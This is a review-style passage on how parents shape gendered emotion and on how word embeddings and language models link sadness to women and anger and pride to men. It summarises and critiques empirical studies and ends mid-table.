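Children copy their parents' expressions from infancy, according to a research review in *Focus on feelings* (van der Pol, 2015). They also learn from their parents which emotions are normal to show at home. But a brother and sister with the same parents see the same examples. If their mother cries and their father shouts, this will affect the children differently only if each copies the parent of their own sex, or if both conclude that crying is for women and shouting is for men.

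The evidence that mothers and fathers set different emotional examples is weaker than the stereotype would suggest. In one study, mothers and fathers from 120 families told their preschool child about a disappointment from their own childhood. The researchers expected sad stories from mothers and angry ones from fathers, but parents told relatively few angry stories. The Dutch mothers did discuss the emotions in the picture book more fully than the fathers, but the differences were usually smaller than 0.2 standard deviations. This could teach children that women talk more about feelings, but only weakly.

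### What do parents want before the baby is born?

In *Prenatal Sex Role Stereotypes*, Imhoff and Hoffmann (2023) studied 304 German couples during pregnancy, when parents have had little chance to react to the child's behaviour. Both parents rated how much they wanted their child to have traits traditionally considered masculine, such as assertiveness, or feminine, such as warmth. They gave these ratings early in the pregnancy, when most did not know the baby's sex, and again a few weeks before the birth, when most did.

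Before the birth, fathers wanted masculine traits more than feminine ones whether they were expecting a boy or a girl, but the difference was larger for a boy (0.82 points on a ten-point scale) than for a girl (0.51 points; d = 0.36). Mothers' wishes hardly depended on the baby's sex (d = 0.03). Fathers expecting a girl were more likely to want a tender and sensitive child, and those expecting a boy wanted a more determined and forceful one.

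The researchers call these answers expectations, but they asked parents what they wished for, so the answers are close to a prescriptive stereotype. A father could want a forceful son without expecting to get one. The traits did not include fear, sadness, anger or pride. A father who wants a forceful son might be impatient when the boy cries, but the study didn't test this.

Eight weeks after the birth, parents rated the traits they thought their baby had and saw boys as slightly more masculine than girls. The difference was clear only in fathers, but the study can't establish that mothers and fathers differed in this. Parents' regular reports of how much the baby cried and how easy it was to comfort did not differ between boys and girls, and adjusting for these reports did not remove the difference in perceived traits. The fathers resemble the expectant men with strong stereotypes in Plant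 and colleagues' last study, who saw an infant's ambiguous expression in a stereotyped way.

### Do parents shape children, or children parents?

A child's temperament, meaning early tendencies such as how active they are and how easily they get upset, affects how parents behave. Parents who treat a daughter and a son differently may therefore be responding to differences between the children. For example, a parent may distract one child and talk to another because that is what calms each of them.

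The Dutch study found signs that children influence how parents talk about emotions. Parents of four- and five-year-olds said less about the emotions in the book when the child raised them more often, probably because the child was already doing the talking. *Thai and American mothers socialize preschoolers' emotional development differently* (Rochanavibhata and Marian, 2023) found that conversations between mothers and sons were more emotionally intense than those between mothers and daughters in both countries, and that boys showed more negative behaviour when discussing past events. The boys' behaviour could be a result of how mothers treat them or a reason for it. Children also influence what parents say about gender. *Triadic Family Conversations About Gender* (Groeneveld, van der Pol and colleagues) describes the preschoolers in 142 families as "driving forces" in these conversations.

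Biology and upbringing can work together. In *Gender, Emotion, and the Family*, Brody considers biological, social and developmental causes and concludes that nurture has much more influence than biology. But Brody also argues that parents are partly responding to existing differences. Baby boys tend to be somewhat more active and excitable, and girls tend to talk earlier. Parents may therefore try harder to calm a son and find it easier to discuss feelings with a daughter. Each child then gets more practice at what they were already inclined to do, which widens a small early difference.

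Chaplin later proposed a similar model, which combines biological, psychological and social causes and adds that gender differences depend on the child's age and situation. This fits her meta-analysis with Aldao, in which the differences changed with age and were smaller when children were with their parents. The model is hard to test as a whole because a mixture of causes could explain almost any pattern, but its individual links are easier to test, such as whether parents of excitable babies later talk less about sadness.

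Some evidence suggests that parents talk about emotion differently with girls and boys before the children themselves differ. Fivush's group followed 17 children from about age three to nearly six. At the start, girls and boys talked about emotion equally, but parents already talked about it more with daughters. By the end, girls used a wider range of emotion words. If the parents' talk caused this difference, it is puzzling that Aznar and Tenenbaum found almost no difference in how much mothers talk about emotion with daughters and sons.

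Children's temperament is less likely to explain how parents label pictured children than to explain other parental behaviour, since parents used the same labels with sons and daughters. *Gender-Differentiated Emotion Socialization* (Portengen, Harrewijn and colleagues, 2025) tested this directly and again found that parents called sad children in pictures "girl" more often than "boy". Neither the children's behaviour and emotional expressions nor the parents' brain responses to people who broke gender stereotypes predicted which parents did this. Most parents in a culture may share the habit, in which case differences between families would not reveal where it comes from.

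### What would separate the causes?

Researchers can't assign babies to parents at random, but they could train a randomly chosen half of a group of parents to discuss sadness, fear and anger in the same way with sons and daughters. If the gap between girls' and boys' emotions then shrank in the trained families, parents must cause part of it. If the training changed how parents talked but not their children's emotions, parents' conversations are probably not an important cause.

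Such an experiment would have to be very large, because the gap in internalising emotion that Chaplin and Aldao found between girls and boys was only 0.10 standard deviations. By a rough calculation, researchers who observed each child once would need about 12,500 children to have a good chance of detecting the effect of training, even if it removed the gap completely. Observing the same children many times would reduce the number, because a child's mood on any one day would affect the results less.

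A cheaper study could follow families from pregnancy, as Imhoff and Hoffmann did, but continue until the children start school. Before the birth, it would need to record what the parents want. Afterwards, observers who don't know the baby's sex would need to measure its temperament. Repeated measurements of the mother, father and child would show whose behaviour changes first. These measurements should cover each emotion separately and take place at home as well as in a laboratory.

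Studies of how parents shape children's emotions also need to account for genes, because an anxious parent may pass on a tendency to anxiety as well as set an example of it. Studying adoptive families would help, because adoptive parents usually aren't biologically related to their child. Researchers could also compare how parents treat boy-girl twins during the same week, since the twins are the same age and have the same parents. But the twins may differ in temperament, so researchers would need to measure it before the parents had much time to influence it.

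## Does written text carry the same associations?

Language models learn mostly from text, so they could pick up gender-emotion stereotypes from books, articles and posts. In written text, words for sadness tend to be associated more with women and words for anger more with men, though the difference is often small. The results for fear are conflicting, and there is very little evidence on pride.

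### How do researchers measure an association?

Most of these studies use word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers computed from the words that appear near it. Words with similar neighbours get similar lists.

The simplest embedding is a row of counts. Suppose we count how often four words appear close to "cried", "shouted" and "bought" in a small, invented corpus:

| Word | Near "cried" | Near "shouted" | Near "bought" |
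|---|---|---|---|
| woman | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| man | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| sad | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| angry | 1 | 4 | 1 |

The usual way to compare two rows is cosine similarity. We multiply the matching numbers, add up the results, and divide by the lengths of both rows. A row's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. For "woman" and "sad":

(3 × 4 + 1 × 1 + 4 × 1) / (√26 × √18) = 17 / 21.6 = 0.79

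For "man" and "sad", the same calculation gives 11 / 21.6 = 0.51. A value of 1 means two words have the same neighbours in the same proportions, and 0 means they share no neighbours. "Sad" is therefore closer to "woman" than to "man" by 0.28, and "angry" is closer to "man" by the same amount.

Dividing by the lengths matters because writers mention men more often than women. In the 3.5 million books studied in *Unsupervised Discovery of Gendered Language through Latent-Variable Modeling* (2019), nouns for men appear about 63 million times and nouns for women about 30 million. If every count for "man" in the table doubled, the similarity between "man" and "sad" would still be 0.51.

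Real embeddings replace the counts with a few hundred numbers per word. A program adjusts these numbers until they reflect which words occur together. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (Sutton, Lansdall-Welfare and Cristianini, 2018) used an embedding with 300 numbers for each of 400,000 words, built from Wikipedia and news reports. No single number has an obvious meaning, so researchers compare words by their whole lists of numbers.

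A single pair of words gives an unreliable measure, so the Word Embedding Association Test, which Caliskan and colleagues published in 2017, uses sets of words. For each emotion word, it takes the average similarity to a set of female words, such as "she" and "mother", and subtracts the average similarity to a set of male words. It then averages these differences over all the emotion words.

The score can still depend on which words the researchers choose. When Sutton and colleagues used a short list of first names, male names seemed slightly more positive than female ones, but the difference disappeared with a much longer list of baby names. *Gendered Cultural Discourse in Japan across the Prewar-Postwar Transition* (2025) redraws the words at random 1,000 times to see how much the score changes.

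A high similarity also doesn't show that anyone described women as sad. In the example, "woman" and "sad" are close because both appear near "cried", and the sentence "The man was sad that the woman had cried" would bring them closer. The 2019 study of books avoids this problem by counting only adjectives and verbs grammatically linked to a noun, as in "the heartbroken widow".

### What do books and newspapers show?

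Leavy, Meaney and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Gender Bias in Machine Learning Data Sets*, compared 16,426 volumes of nineteenth-century fiction with every article that *The Guardian*, a British newspaper, published online from 2009 to 2018. They extracted the 20 emotion terms most closely associated with women and men. In the fiction, the terms' average similarity was 0.101 to "women" and 0.056 to "men". In the newspaper, the two averages were about equal, at 0.078 and 0.089.

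This difference could reflect subject matter rather than a stereotype fading over a century. Novelists write about private feelings, while much of a newspaper is about politics, business and sport. To measure change, researchers would have to compare old novels with new ones. The averages also pool all the emotion terms, so if *The Guardian* put sadness nearer to women and anger nearer to men, the two could cancel out and the average would look equal.

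*Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues, 2017) gives a better view of change because it uses a separate embedding for each decade of the twentieth century, built from a collection of books and other texts designed for comparing decades. "Hysterical" was among the five adjectives most associated with women in 1920 but was not in the top 100 by 1990. "Emotional" was not in the top ten in 1910 or 1950, but it was in 1990. Garg and colleagues warn that single-word rankings are noisy, and in a different embedding, built from Google News, "hysterical" was still closer to women than "emotional" was. Even so, the rise of "emotional" fits the American polls, in which the belief that women are more emotional was as strong as ever in 2000.

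For jobs, Garg and colleagues could test whether embeddings reflect what people believe or what is true, because the census records how many women do each one. People's ratings of how stereotypically female a job is explained 66% of the variation in the embedding, and the real share of women explained 41%. When the researchers entered both into one analysis, only the ratings still helped explain the variation. The embeddings were also in line with the ratings that Williams and Best's participants gave to adjectives such as "fearful", but this doesn't show whether text follows belief or behaviour, because no census records how fearful women and men are. Researchers could attempt a similar test for emotions by comparing embeddings with both people's beliefs and diary records of what women and men feel.

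Stories can also link emotion to gender through their plots. In *The Cinderella Complex*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2018) scored how happy the words around each character were in 7,226 books, 6,087 film synopses and 1,109 film scripts. In a synopsis of *Cinderella*, the heroine's score rises when she meets the prince, while his changes much less. In all three collections, female characters' scores rose more than male characters' when a character of the other sex appeared in the same sentence.

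Xu and colleagues averaged the rises but not the falls, so female characters whose fortunes swing more in both directions would produce the same result. Their happiness scores for words also agreed only moderately with human ratings (a correlation of 0.53). The study is therefore reasonable evidence that stories tie women's happiness to men, but it provides no evidence about fear or anger.

### Which emotions lie closest to women and to men?

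The clearest results for single emotions come from Chinese. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of Gender Bias in Social Perception and Judgement*, used an embedding built from Baidu Encyclopedia, an online encyclopedia similar to Wikipedia. They scored 12,251 words from −1 (most feminine) to 1 (most masculine) by comparing each with male words such as "father" and female words such as "mother". They took the emotion categories from a Chinese dictionary of emotion words. The table shows five of the seven categories.

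| Emotion category | Number of words | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 4,694 | 0.030 |
| Anger | 169 | 0.025 |
| Fear | 538 | −0.025 |
| Sadness | 917 | −0.089 |
| Happiness | 99 | −0.130 |

The order matches the stereotype, with anger on the male side, sadness on the female side and fear near the middle. Anger and disgust differed reliably from the other emotions, and so did sadness and happiness. But the gap between anger and sadness is only 0.114 on a 2-unit scale. "Disgust" must also be a very broad category, since it contains more than a third of all the words.

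The most masculine words in this embedding concern war and power, such as "invincible" and "army horse". Anger words may lie near men partly because the encyclopedia covers many wars, and most of the people in those articles are men. Happiness and sadness both lie on the female side, which fits the belief that women are more emotional. Their being on the same side could also be a side effect of the method, because people use opposites in similar sentences ("she was happy", "she was sad"), which gives them similar neighbours.

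English books show a similar pattern in the adjectives attached to nouns. In the 2019 study, the negative adjectives most typical of women included "heartbroken", and those most typical of men included "brutal". The positive adjectives typical of men included "brave", which fits the idea that men aren't supposed to be afraid. Overall, descriptions of women and men did not differ reliably in how positive or negative they were.

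The nearest evidence on pride comes from amateur fiction and covers only arrogance, one sense of the word. In *Shirtless and Dangerous*, Fast, Vachovsky and Bernstein (2016) analysed 1.8 billion words of stories from the website Wattpad. After allowing for the larger number of male characters, they found that words for arrogance were used 1.3 times as often for men as for women, and "cocky" about seven times as often.

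The most recent large study, *Gender Attribution in Causal Beliefs* (Shi and Morstatter, 2026), collected millions of English tweets from three days in 2022 and 2023. It used language models to find statements about cause and effect, such as a tweet blaming someone's mother for their trust issues. In negative tweets, female causes were more often linked to effects like "crying", "pain" and "anxiety", and male causes to effects like "war". In positive tweets, women were associated with "love" and "tears", and men with "strength" and "power".

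The person who cries in these tweets need not be the woman mentioned, so the result may not reflect the link between women and sadness. Someone who writes "my girlfriend left and I can't stop crying" names a woman as the cause and may well be a man. The study shows that people use words for women and words of distress in the same sentence, which is enough to bring them together in an embedding. It doesn't show that people describe women as distressed.

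### Text about women and text by women

Text about women can show what writers believe or have noticed about them, while text by women can show which emotions women express in writing and is closer to the evidence on behaviour. The two can differ, and English word embeddings mostly reflect text about women. A woman who writes about her own sadness usually writes "I", which men use too, so her writing does little to bring "sad" closer to "she".

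Fast and colleagues found that female authors on Wattpad were as likely as male authors to use gender stereotypes. However, *The Emotion Dynamics of Literary Novels* (2024) found that male characters created by male authors used the most excited language in dialogue, though it covered only 28 novels.

Mohammad and Yang (2013), in *Tracking Sentiment in Mail*, counted emotion words in 32,045 work emails by 41 women and 89 men at Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001. Women used relatively more words for joy and sadness, while men used relatively more words for trust and, contrary to the stereotype, fear. Both sexes used more joyful words when they wrote to women. Women used the most sadness words with other women, and men used many fear words with other men.

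The men at Enron may have used more fear words because of their work, not because they were more frightened. Mohammad and Yang used a list of about 14,200 words that ordinary people had linked to emotions, in which "tree" is a joy word and "worship" is a fear word. There were also only 41 women, so a few who wrote a lot could have had a large influence on the totals.

More recent studies have conflicting results. In *Exploring Gender Differences in Chronic Pain Discussions on Reddit* (2025), women's posts contained more fear and sadness and men's more anger, as the stereotype predicts. Posts that scored high for fear were often about symptoms and medication side effects. *Examining gender and cultural influences on customer emotions* (2025) reports no reliable difference between women and men in basic emotions such as anger, sadness and fear. In *Feminist voices, partisan networks* (2026),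 about 50% of tweets by women in the European Parliament were positive, compared with 41% of those by men.

All such comparisons face the problem that classifiers, the programs that label the emotion in a text, make more mistakes with men's writing than with women's. Smirnov, Aroyehun and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men*, found this with word lists, older machine learning and large language models. They tested the classifiers on 1.7 million posts from TalkLife, a site where people tag each post with their own mood. People also make more mistakes with men's writing. When volunteers guessed the emotion behind 1,001 short descriptions of events, they were wrong 27.8% of the time for men's descriptions and 23.6% for women's.

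If 40 in every 100 posts by each sex express loneliness, and a classifier misses 20% of the women's and 30% of the men's, it will find 32 lonely posts by women and 28 by men. The women will seem 14% lonelier, although the two groups are equally lonely. Smirnov and colleagues calculate that the real errors could create a gap of more than 10% in about half of the cases they tested, and as much as 50% in the worst.

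Some of the positivity gap between male and female members of the European Parliament could therefore come from the software, as could some of the extra fear and sadness in women's posts about pain. The men's extra anger is harder to explain this way, since a program that misses men's emotions should make men look less angry. The error was also among the smallest for posts people had tagged "angry", though among the largest for those tagged "furious".

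### Why text need not match behaviour

Writers leave out what readers will take for granted and mention what is striking, which researchers call reporting bias. Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme described it in 2013, and *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) repeats one of their examples, that news reports mention plane crashes far more than motorcycle crashes, although motorcycle crashes may be more common. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) shows that writers are also less likely to mention the colour of things that are nearly always the same colour.

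If people expect women to cry, a crying man is more worth mentioning. Suppose 100 women and 50 men in a town cry in public in a year, and local writers mention one in ten of the women and one in five of the men. Their texts will contain ten of each. A researcher who counted them would conclude that men and women cry equally often, even though twice as many women cried and everybody believed that women cried more.

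Leavy and colleagues found traces in *The Guardian* of the habit of stating gender when it is unexpected. In 2009, its journalists wrote "male nurse" because most nurses are women. The newspaper may have used "female anger" in 2018 for the same reason. But it also used "male rage" and "male pride" that year, and surprise can't explain those phrases if readers already thought of rage and pride as male.

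Leavy and colleagues suggest that such phrases also appear because articles about sexism have to name the stereotypes they criticise. A column complaining that people call women hysterical puts "women" and "hysterical" in the same sentence, just as a sexist column would. An embedding does not distinguish between the two uses, so newspaper articles criticising a stereotype could strengthen the association.

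Fiction can instead exaggerate a difference, because novelists don't have to report real events and can give characters the emotions that readers expect. Text can therefore understate or exaggerate a real difference, and researchers can't tell which has happened without separate evidence about behaviour.

### How could a belief get into a model?

For a stereotype to pass from people to a model's answers, writers have to put it into text, and the findings above suggest that they often do. The model's developers then have to include that text in the training data. Their choice of text matters because an association between women and emotion that is clear in Victorian novels may be absent from a newspaper. The model also has to learn the association, and a user's question has to bring it out. Developers may also weaken the association by further training the model on answers that people approve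 of.

There is some direct evidence that models learn such associations from text. Leavy and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers swapped men and women in a system's training text, and its predictions became less biased.

Larger models may not copy text so directly. Earlier research had found that small models exaggerate reporting bias. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) asked models for the typical colours of objects and found that very large ones such as GPT-3 overcame some of this bias. Emotion may be a harder case than colour, because a large corpus includes plain statements that bananas are yellow, while plain statements about women and emotion often repeat the stereotype or criticise it. When Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues had a model answer as a woman who felt guilty about a sin, its answer described being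 "socialized to internalize the belief" that she was flawed, which sounds more like an essay on sexism than a memory of guilt.

*Guilt by Association* (2026) tests whether a learned association affects what current models write. It uses 124 things, such as a cosmetics store or a hardware store, that people associate with one sex and that an older word embedding associates with the same sex. Models were given sentences such as "Someone shopped at a cosmetics store", and the study measured their predictions of the person's gender. Every model's predictions shifted towards the stereotype, compared with a sentence about "some store". When the person had only walked past the shop, which is hardly a clue to gender, the effect was still 81% as large on average.

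The experiment did not include emotions, and it tested inferences from a concept to gender, whereas emotion attribution goes from gender to a feeling. It still suggests that associations like those found in embeddings persist in much newer models, and that they have an effect even where they are irrelevant.

### What should we expect to find in models?

If models have absorbed people's beliefs about emotion, their gender stereotypes should be strongest for sadness and anger. People's stereotypes about these two emotions are the best established in psychological research, and the Chinese embedding associated them with opposite genders. The effect should be weaker for fear, because its gender associations in text are inconsistent. Pride is hard to predict because there is little evidence about it from either psychology or text.

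The effect should also depend on the situation, as people's stereotypes do. A model that has learned these stereotypes should be more likely to describe a woman as sad after a quarrel with a friend than after losing a client, and should predict more anger from an executive than from a trainee. If it gives the same answer in every situation, it has probably learned a cruder rule that links women to sadness and men to anger.

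Finally, the effect should shrink when the text gives evidence about the individual, because people rely on gender most when a story or a face is ambiguous. If a story says that a woman slammed the door and swore, her gender should make little difference to how readers judge her emotion. Models may not behave this way, because a model that gives weight to the irrelevant walk past the cosmetics store may also give weight to a woman's gender after the story has made her anger plain.

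## Do language models assign emotions by gender?

Most language models that researchers have tested assign emotions by gender. They name anger and pride more often when told to answer as a man, and sadness more often when told to answer as a woman. The gap for fear is much smaller. However, the best evidence comes from models released in 2023, and newer models differ so much that a result for one is a poor guide to another.

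### Answering as a man and as a woman

Researchers usually test this with a persona prompt, which tells a language model to answer as a given kind of person. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues ran the first large test in January and February 2024. They took event descriptions from ISEAR, the survey in which students recalled one occasion when they felt each of seven emotions, and kept 7,586 after removing blanks. They gave each event to five models: three sizes of Meta's Llama 2, OpenAI's GPT-4, and a small model from the French company Mistral.

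The researchers used three wordings for the persona, so each model got every event six times, three times as a man and three times as a woman. One wording told the model to adopt the identity of a man (or a woman) and answer "in strict accordance with the nature of this identity". The model then had to name, in a single word, the main emotion it would feel. The main strength of this design is that the event and the question stay the same, so any difference between the two sets of answers has to come from the word "man" or "woman".

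The models gave 227,580 answers. The researchers dropped replies of more than one word, which included the refusals, and merged variants such as "angry" and "anger". This left 212,936 answers containing 471 different words. The table shows how often the models gave six of the most common emotions. Each ratio divides the larger count by the smaller one.

| Emotion | As a man | As a woman | Ratio, all five models | Ratio, GPT-4 and Mistral only |
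|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 13,173 | 7,042 | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Pride | 3,275 | 1,392 | 2.35 | 1.36 |
| Frustration | 9,419 | 5,990 | 1.57 | 1.17 |
| Sadness | 6,886 | 10,635 | 1.54 | 1.23 |
| Joy | 4,415 | 6,520 | 1.48 | 1.31 |
| Fear | 10,604 | 12,589 | 1.19 | 1.05 |

All five models lean the same way on these six emotions. But three of the five are versions of Llama 2, which has the strongest stereotypes, so the totals mostly reflect Meta's models. The largest Llama 2 gave anger five times as often for men as for women (3,270 against 645), while Mistral's model gave it only about a fifth more often for men. Llama 2 also accounts for almost 90% of the gap in fear. GPT-4 gave anger almost twice as often for men, but sadness only 9% more often for women.

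Gender often made no difference. When a model answering as a man gave anger for an event, it also gave anger as a woman 53% of the time, and otherwise it tended to give sadness, fear, hurt or betrayal. If the 53% is a share of individual answers, it amounts to about 7,000 answers, nearly all of the anger the models gave as women. The models therefore seem to have given anger as women almost only for events where they also gave it as men.

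### Stereotype or experience?

Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that the models follow stereotypes rather than women's and men's real experience. Their opening example seems to support this. Llama 2 answered "anger" as a man and "sadness" as a woman for the argument with a close friend, but the woman who reported the argument had described it as a time when she was angry.

To check this more widely, they told one model, the middle-sized Llama 2, to choose among ISEAR's seven emotions for each event, and compared its choices with the emotions listed in the survey. Answering as a man, the model labelled 93% of the anger events as anger (its recall), but only 51% of its anger labels were right (its precision). Answering as a woman, it had a recall of 49% and a precision of 81%.

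Dividing recall by precision gives the number of times the model chose an emotion for every 100 events that people had listed under it:

| Emotion | Chosen as a man | Chosen as a woman |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 182 | 60 |
| Sadness | 104 | 213 |
| Fear | 50 | 69 |
| Joy | 116 | 119 |

The model used anger far too often in the role of a man and too rarely in the role of a woman. As a woman, it also used sadness about twice as often as it should have. It used joy about the right amount in both roles.

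This shows that the model's answers differ from the survey's labels, but not that they differ from how often men and women actually feel each emotion. ISEAR asked each respondent for one event per emotion, so it contains almost the same number of events for all seven. *From Anger to Joy* (Kamruzzaman, Al Monsur and colleagues, 2025) reports 1,096 for anger, 1,096 for sadness and 1,095 for fear. Suppose that in some country men got angry 20 times a month and women 10 times. ISEAR would still have collected one angry event from each man and one from each woman. A model that had learned the true rates would lean towards anger for men whenever a description was unclear, and many of those answers would count as mistakes when compared with the survey's labels.

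The labels do support the narrower claim that ignoring the persona's gender would have given a more accurate guess at what these particular people had felt than following it as the model did.

The researchers' conclusion is probably still right about anger and pride, but the support for it comes from self-report studies, which find no large difference between women and men in either emotion. Counts of one-word answers and average ratings are on different scales, but the research on people shows nothing like a fivefold difference in anger. The case is less clear for sadness and fear, because women do report somewhat more of both when they answer from memory. A model that gave sadness to women slightly more often than to men could be reflecting either a stereotype or a real difference.

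A better test would ask people to describe recent events without naming an emotion, then ask what they had felt. Researchers could compare the gap between women's and men's answers with the gap in a model's answers to the same descriptions. ISEAR could provide an easier test, since respondents also rated how strong each feeling was and how long it lasted. A model could estimate these ratings for a man and for a woman.

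### How much did the prompts contribute?

The prompt gives the model only the person's gender and emphasizes that it should matter. One of the other two wordings instructed the model to stay true to the "characteristics and attributes of this role". An actor told to play "a man", with no other information, would probably fall back on a stereotype too. The experiment therefore shows what models produce when pressed to perform a gender, not what they assume when a user merely mentions being a woman.

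The prompts could have enlarged the gap, but they can't explain why the models linked anger with men and sadness with women. None of the wordings mentions either emotion, and a model with no gendered associations would have given the same emotion for both genders.

The experiment also had no neutral persona, such as "a person", so it is unclear whether the word "man" added anger or the word "woman" removed it.

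The way the models chose their answers may also have widened the gap. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how random the choice is, to zero, so the models always gave their most probable answer. Suppose that for some quarrel a model assigns anger a 45% probability and sadness 40% when answering as a man, and the reverse when answering as a woman. It would answer "anger" every time as a man and "sadness" every time as a woman, although its estimates hardly differ. The preschoolers' forced choice between Elena and Giannis had the same weakness. The counts in the first table show how often gender changes the top answer, not how strongly a model links men with anger. Researchers could measure that strength by recording the probabilities or by sampling many answers to each question.

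The answers the researchers dropped are less of a worry. They make up about 6% of the total, and some of the refusals the researchers describe came when a model answered as a woman. But the gap in anger would disappear only if more than 40% of the dropped answers were cases of women's anger, which is hard to believe.

### Does it depend on language, nationality or relationship?

The pattern also appears outside English. Sadhu, Saha and Shahriyar (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Gendered Stereotypes in Emotional Attributes for Bangla*, put similar questions in Bangla to open and commercial models and found that the emotion the models assigned changed with the gender of the role.

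Kamruzzaman and colleagues combined gender with nationality. They gave four models from 2024 (Gemma 2, Llama 3.2, a Mistral model and GPT-4o mini) the same ISEAR events and told them to answer as people from 110 countries. Nationality alone changed the answers. For a big fight with one's parents, Gemma chose anger when answering as an American and sadness when answering as a Zambian. When the researchers added gender, the models assigned more anger and shame to men in all five world regions compared, and more sadness and fear to women, while joy was about equal.

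They also compared the models' answers with what ISEAR's respondents from 16 countries had reported, but this comparison looks unreliable. In all 16 countries, adding "female" to the nationality raised the models' accuracy on fear by exactly 0.05, and adding "male" lowered it by exactly 0.01. Separate measurements on different people's events would rarely agree so closely. Even if the figures were correct, they would not show that the stereotype helps, because a model that always answered "anger" would be right about every anger event.

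In most of these studies the persona is a stranger, but in *AI Will Always Love You*, Grogan, Kay and Pérez-Ortiz (2025) told Llama 2 and Llama 3 models to be the user's husband, wife, boyfriend, girlfriend or partner, as the makers of companion chatbots do. The user then described treating the model badly, for example by getting upset that dinner wasn't ready. Unlike Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, they also tested the models without a persona for comparison.

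When the models had to pick an emotion from a list, Grogan and colleagues found no significant evidence that a persona made the choices more stereotyped overall, but anger was an exception. In the abusive situations, the largest Llama 3 chose anger more often as a husband or boyfriend than as a woman, as a "partner" or with no persona. In the situations about control, it chose anger about as often with a male persona as with none. When it could answer freely, anger was its most common answer both as a husband and with no persona, but as a boyfriend it leaned more towards "hurt". The word used for a relationship can apparently matter as much as gender.

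The null result is weaker evidence than it appears, because the list of emotions left out sadness and fear. The researchers counted pride and anger as men's emotions, guilt, sympathy and happiness as women's, and distress as neutral. Female and gender-neutral personas often chose distress where male ones chose anger. That resembles the usual pattern of angry men and sad women, but the female personas' score could not reflect it because distress counted as neutral. The researchers also repeated each prompt only about three times.

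Other details in a persona can matter more than gender. *Personality Shapes Gender Bias in Persona-Conditioned LLM Narratives Across English and Hindi* (2026) measured how stereotyped models' stories were when the persona had both a gender and a personality. Gender alone changed the stereotype score, but several traits, such as agreeableness and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people), changed it more. People similarly rely less on gender when they know more about someone.

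### Who has the feelings in generated stories?

A model writing a story has to assign emotions to its characters, without being told to match them to gender. In *From Individuals to Interactions*, Xu and Wang (2025) asked six models that accept both text and images to write about a man and a woman in situations such as a disagreement between programming contest teammates about their presentation. Each of the 1,440 prompts came with a picture that two people had checked for gender stereotypes. Xu and Wang then counted the emotion words in the sentences about each character.

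| Model | Average extra emotion words per story | Character who got them |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, smaller version | 3.2 | Woman |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 3.0 | Woman |
| Qwen2.5-VL, larger version | 3.0 | Woman |
| GPT-4o | 1.5 | Woman |
| Janus-Pro | 0.5 | Woman |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 4.6 | Man |

Five of the six models gave the woman more emotion words, which fits the stereotype that women are more emotional. The differences are small compared with the usual gap between two characters in a story. Xu and Wang also had four of the models write stories about two women or two men, and in those stories one character had about 14 more emotion words than the other. In stories about a man and a woman, the gap was about 17, regardless of which character had more.

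Gemini's reversal may have occurred because its male characters did more, which gave them more chances to feel something. They were the subject of a sentence about one more time per story than its female characters, while the other models were close to even. The count also combines all emotions, so it can't show whether the women were sad and the men angry. Telling Gemini to write fairly cut its gap from 4.6 words to 1.2, but the same instruction slightly widened the gap in the larger Qwen model.

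In stories written by language models, *Insidious by Design* (2026) found a gender difference that a word count would miss. Female characters had rich inner lives and duties to other people, while male characters were more likely to have plans, projects and careers. Characters whose names did not reveal their gender were written like the female ones. The stories about women may have been better written.

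Models also write different stories for girls than for boys. Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues (2026), in *Once Upon a Bias*, collected 62,873 bedtime stories from 16 models asked to write for a daughter or a son. Stories for sons had 8.5% more words about agency (action and ambition) and 6.7% fewer about communion (warmth and closeness to others). All 15 models with enough usable stories leaned this way, though one only very slightly. The researchers didn't count emotion words, but warmth is part of the same stereotype of women.

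A parent would not notice this difference in any one story. The stories used about 35 agency words per 1,000 for sons and 32 for daughters, a difference of less than half a word in a 150-word bedtime story. Any effect on children would have to build up over many evenings, and nobody has tested whether it does.

Similar differences appear in writing for adults. *Who Gets Which Message?* (2026) examined messages about climate policy that models wrote for women and for men. Llama 3.3's messages for women contained more caring and sadness. GPT-4o's messages contained more gratitude when written for women and more approval when written for men.

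Language models can also infer gender from emotion. In *From Bias Mitigation to Bias Negotiation* (2026), GPT-4o had to guess whether a woman or a man had written a review. When the prompt didn't mention emotion, it answered "woman" more than 90% of the time, regardless of the writer's gender. When the prompt drew its attention to emotion, it answered "woman" for 86% of the women's reviews and 62% of the men's. It cited a wide range of feelings as signs of a woman, and flat emotion or anger as signs of a man. Its accuracy rose from 53% to 62%, so these clues were somewhat useful for these reviews.

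### What do newer models do?

Nobody seems to have repeated the 2024 persona experiment with the models of 2026. *Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test. It covers six models, questioned in January 2026. Each model acted as a hiring manager who had just hired "Candidate A", knew only the candidate's sex, and had to rate the candidate on a standard personality questionnaire. One of the questionnaire's scales, Emotionality, covers fearfulness, anxiety, dependence and sentimentality, but not anger or pride. It includes items such as whether the person is very fearful of physical danger.

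Each model rated 400 women and 400 men in each of four languages. The table shows the effect size d for Emotionality, where a positive number means higher ratings for women. The last row gives the difference between women's and men's self-descriptions on the same questionnaire.

| Rater | English | Korean | Japanese | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.49 | 2.04 | 1.72 | 1.52 |
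| GPT-5.2 | 1.76 | 0.93 | 1.47 | 1.35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| Syn-Pro (Japan) | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| HyperCLOVA X (South Korea) | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
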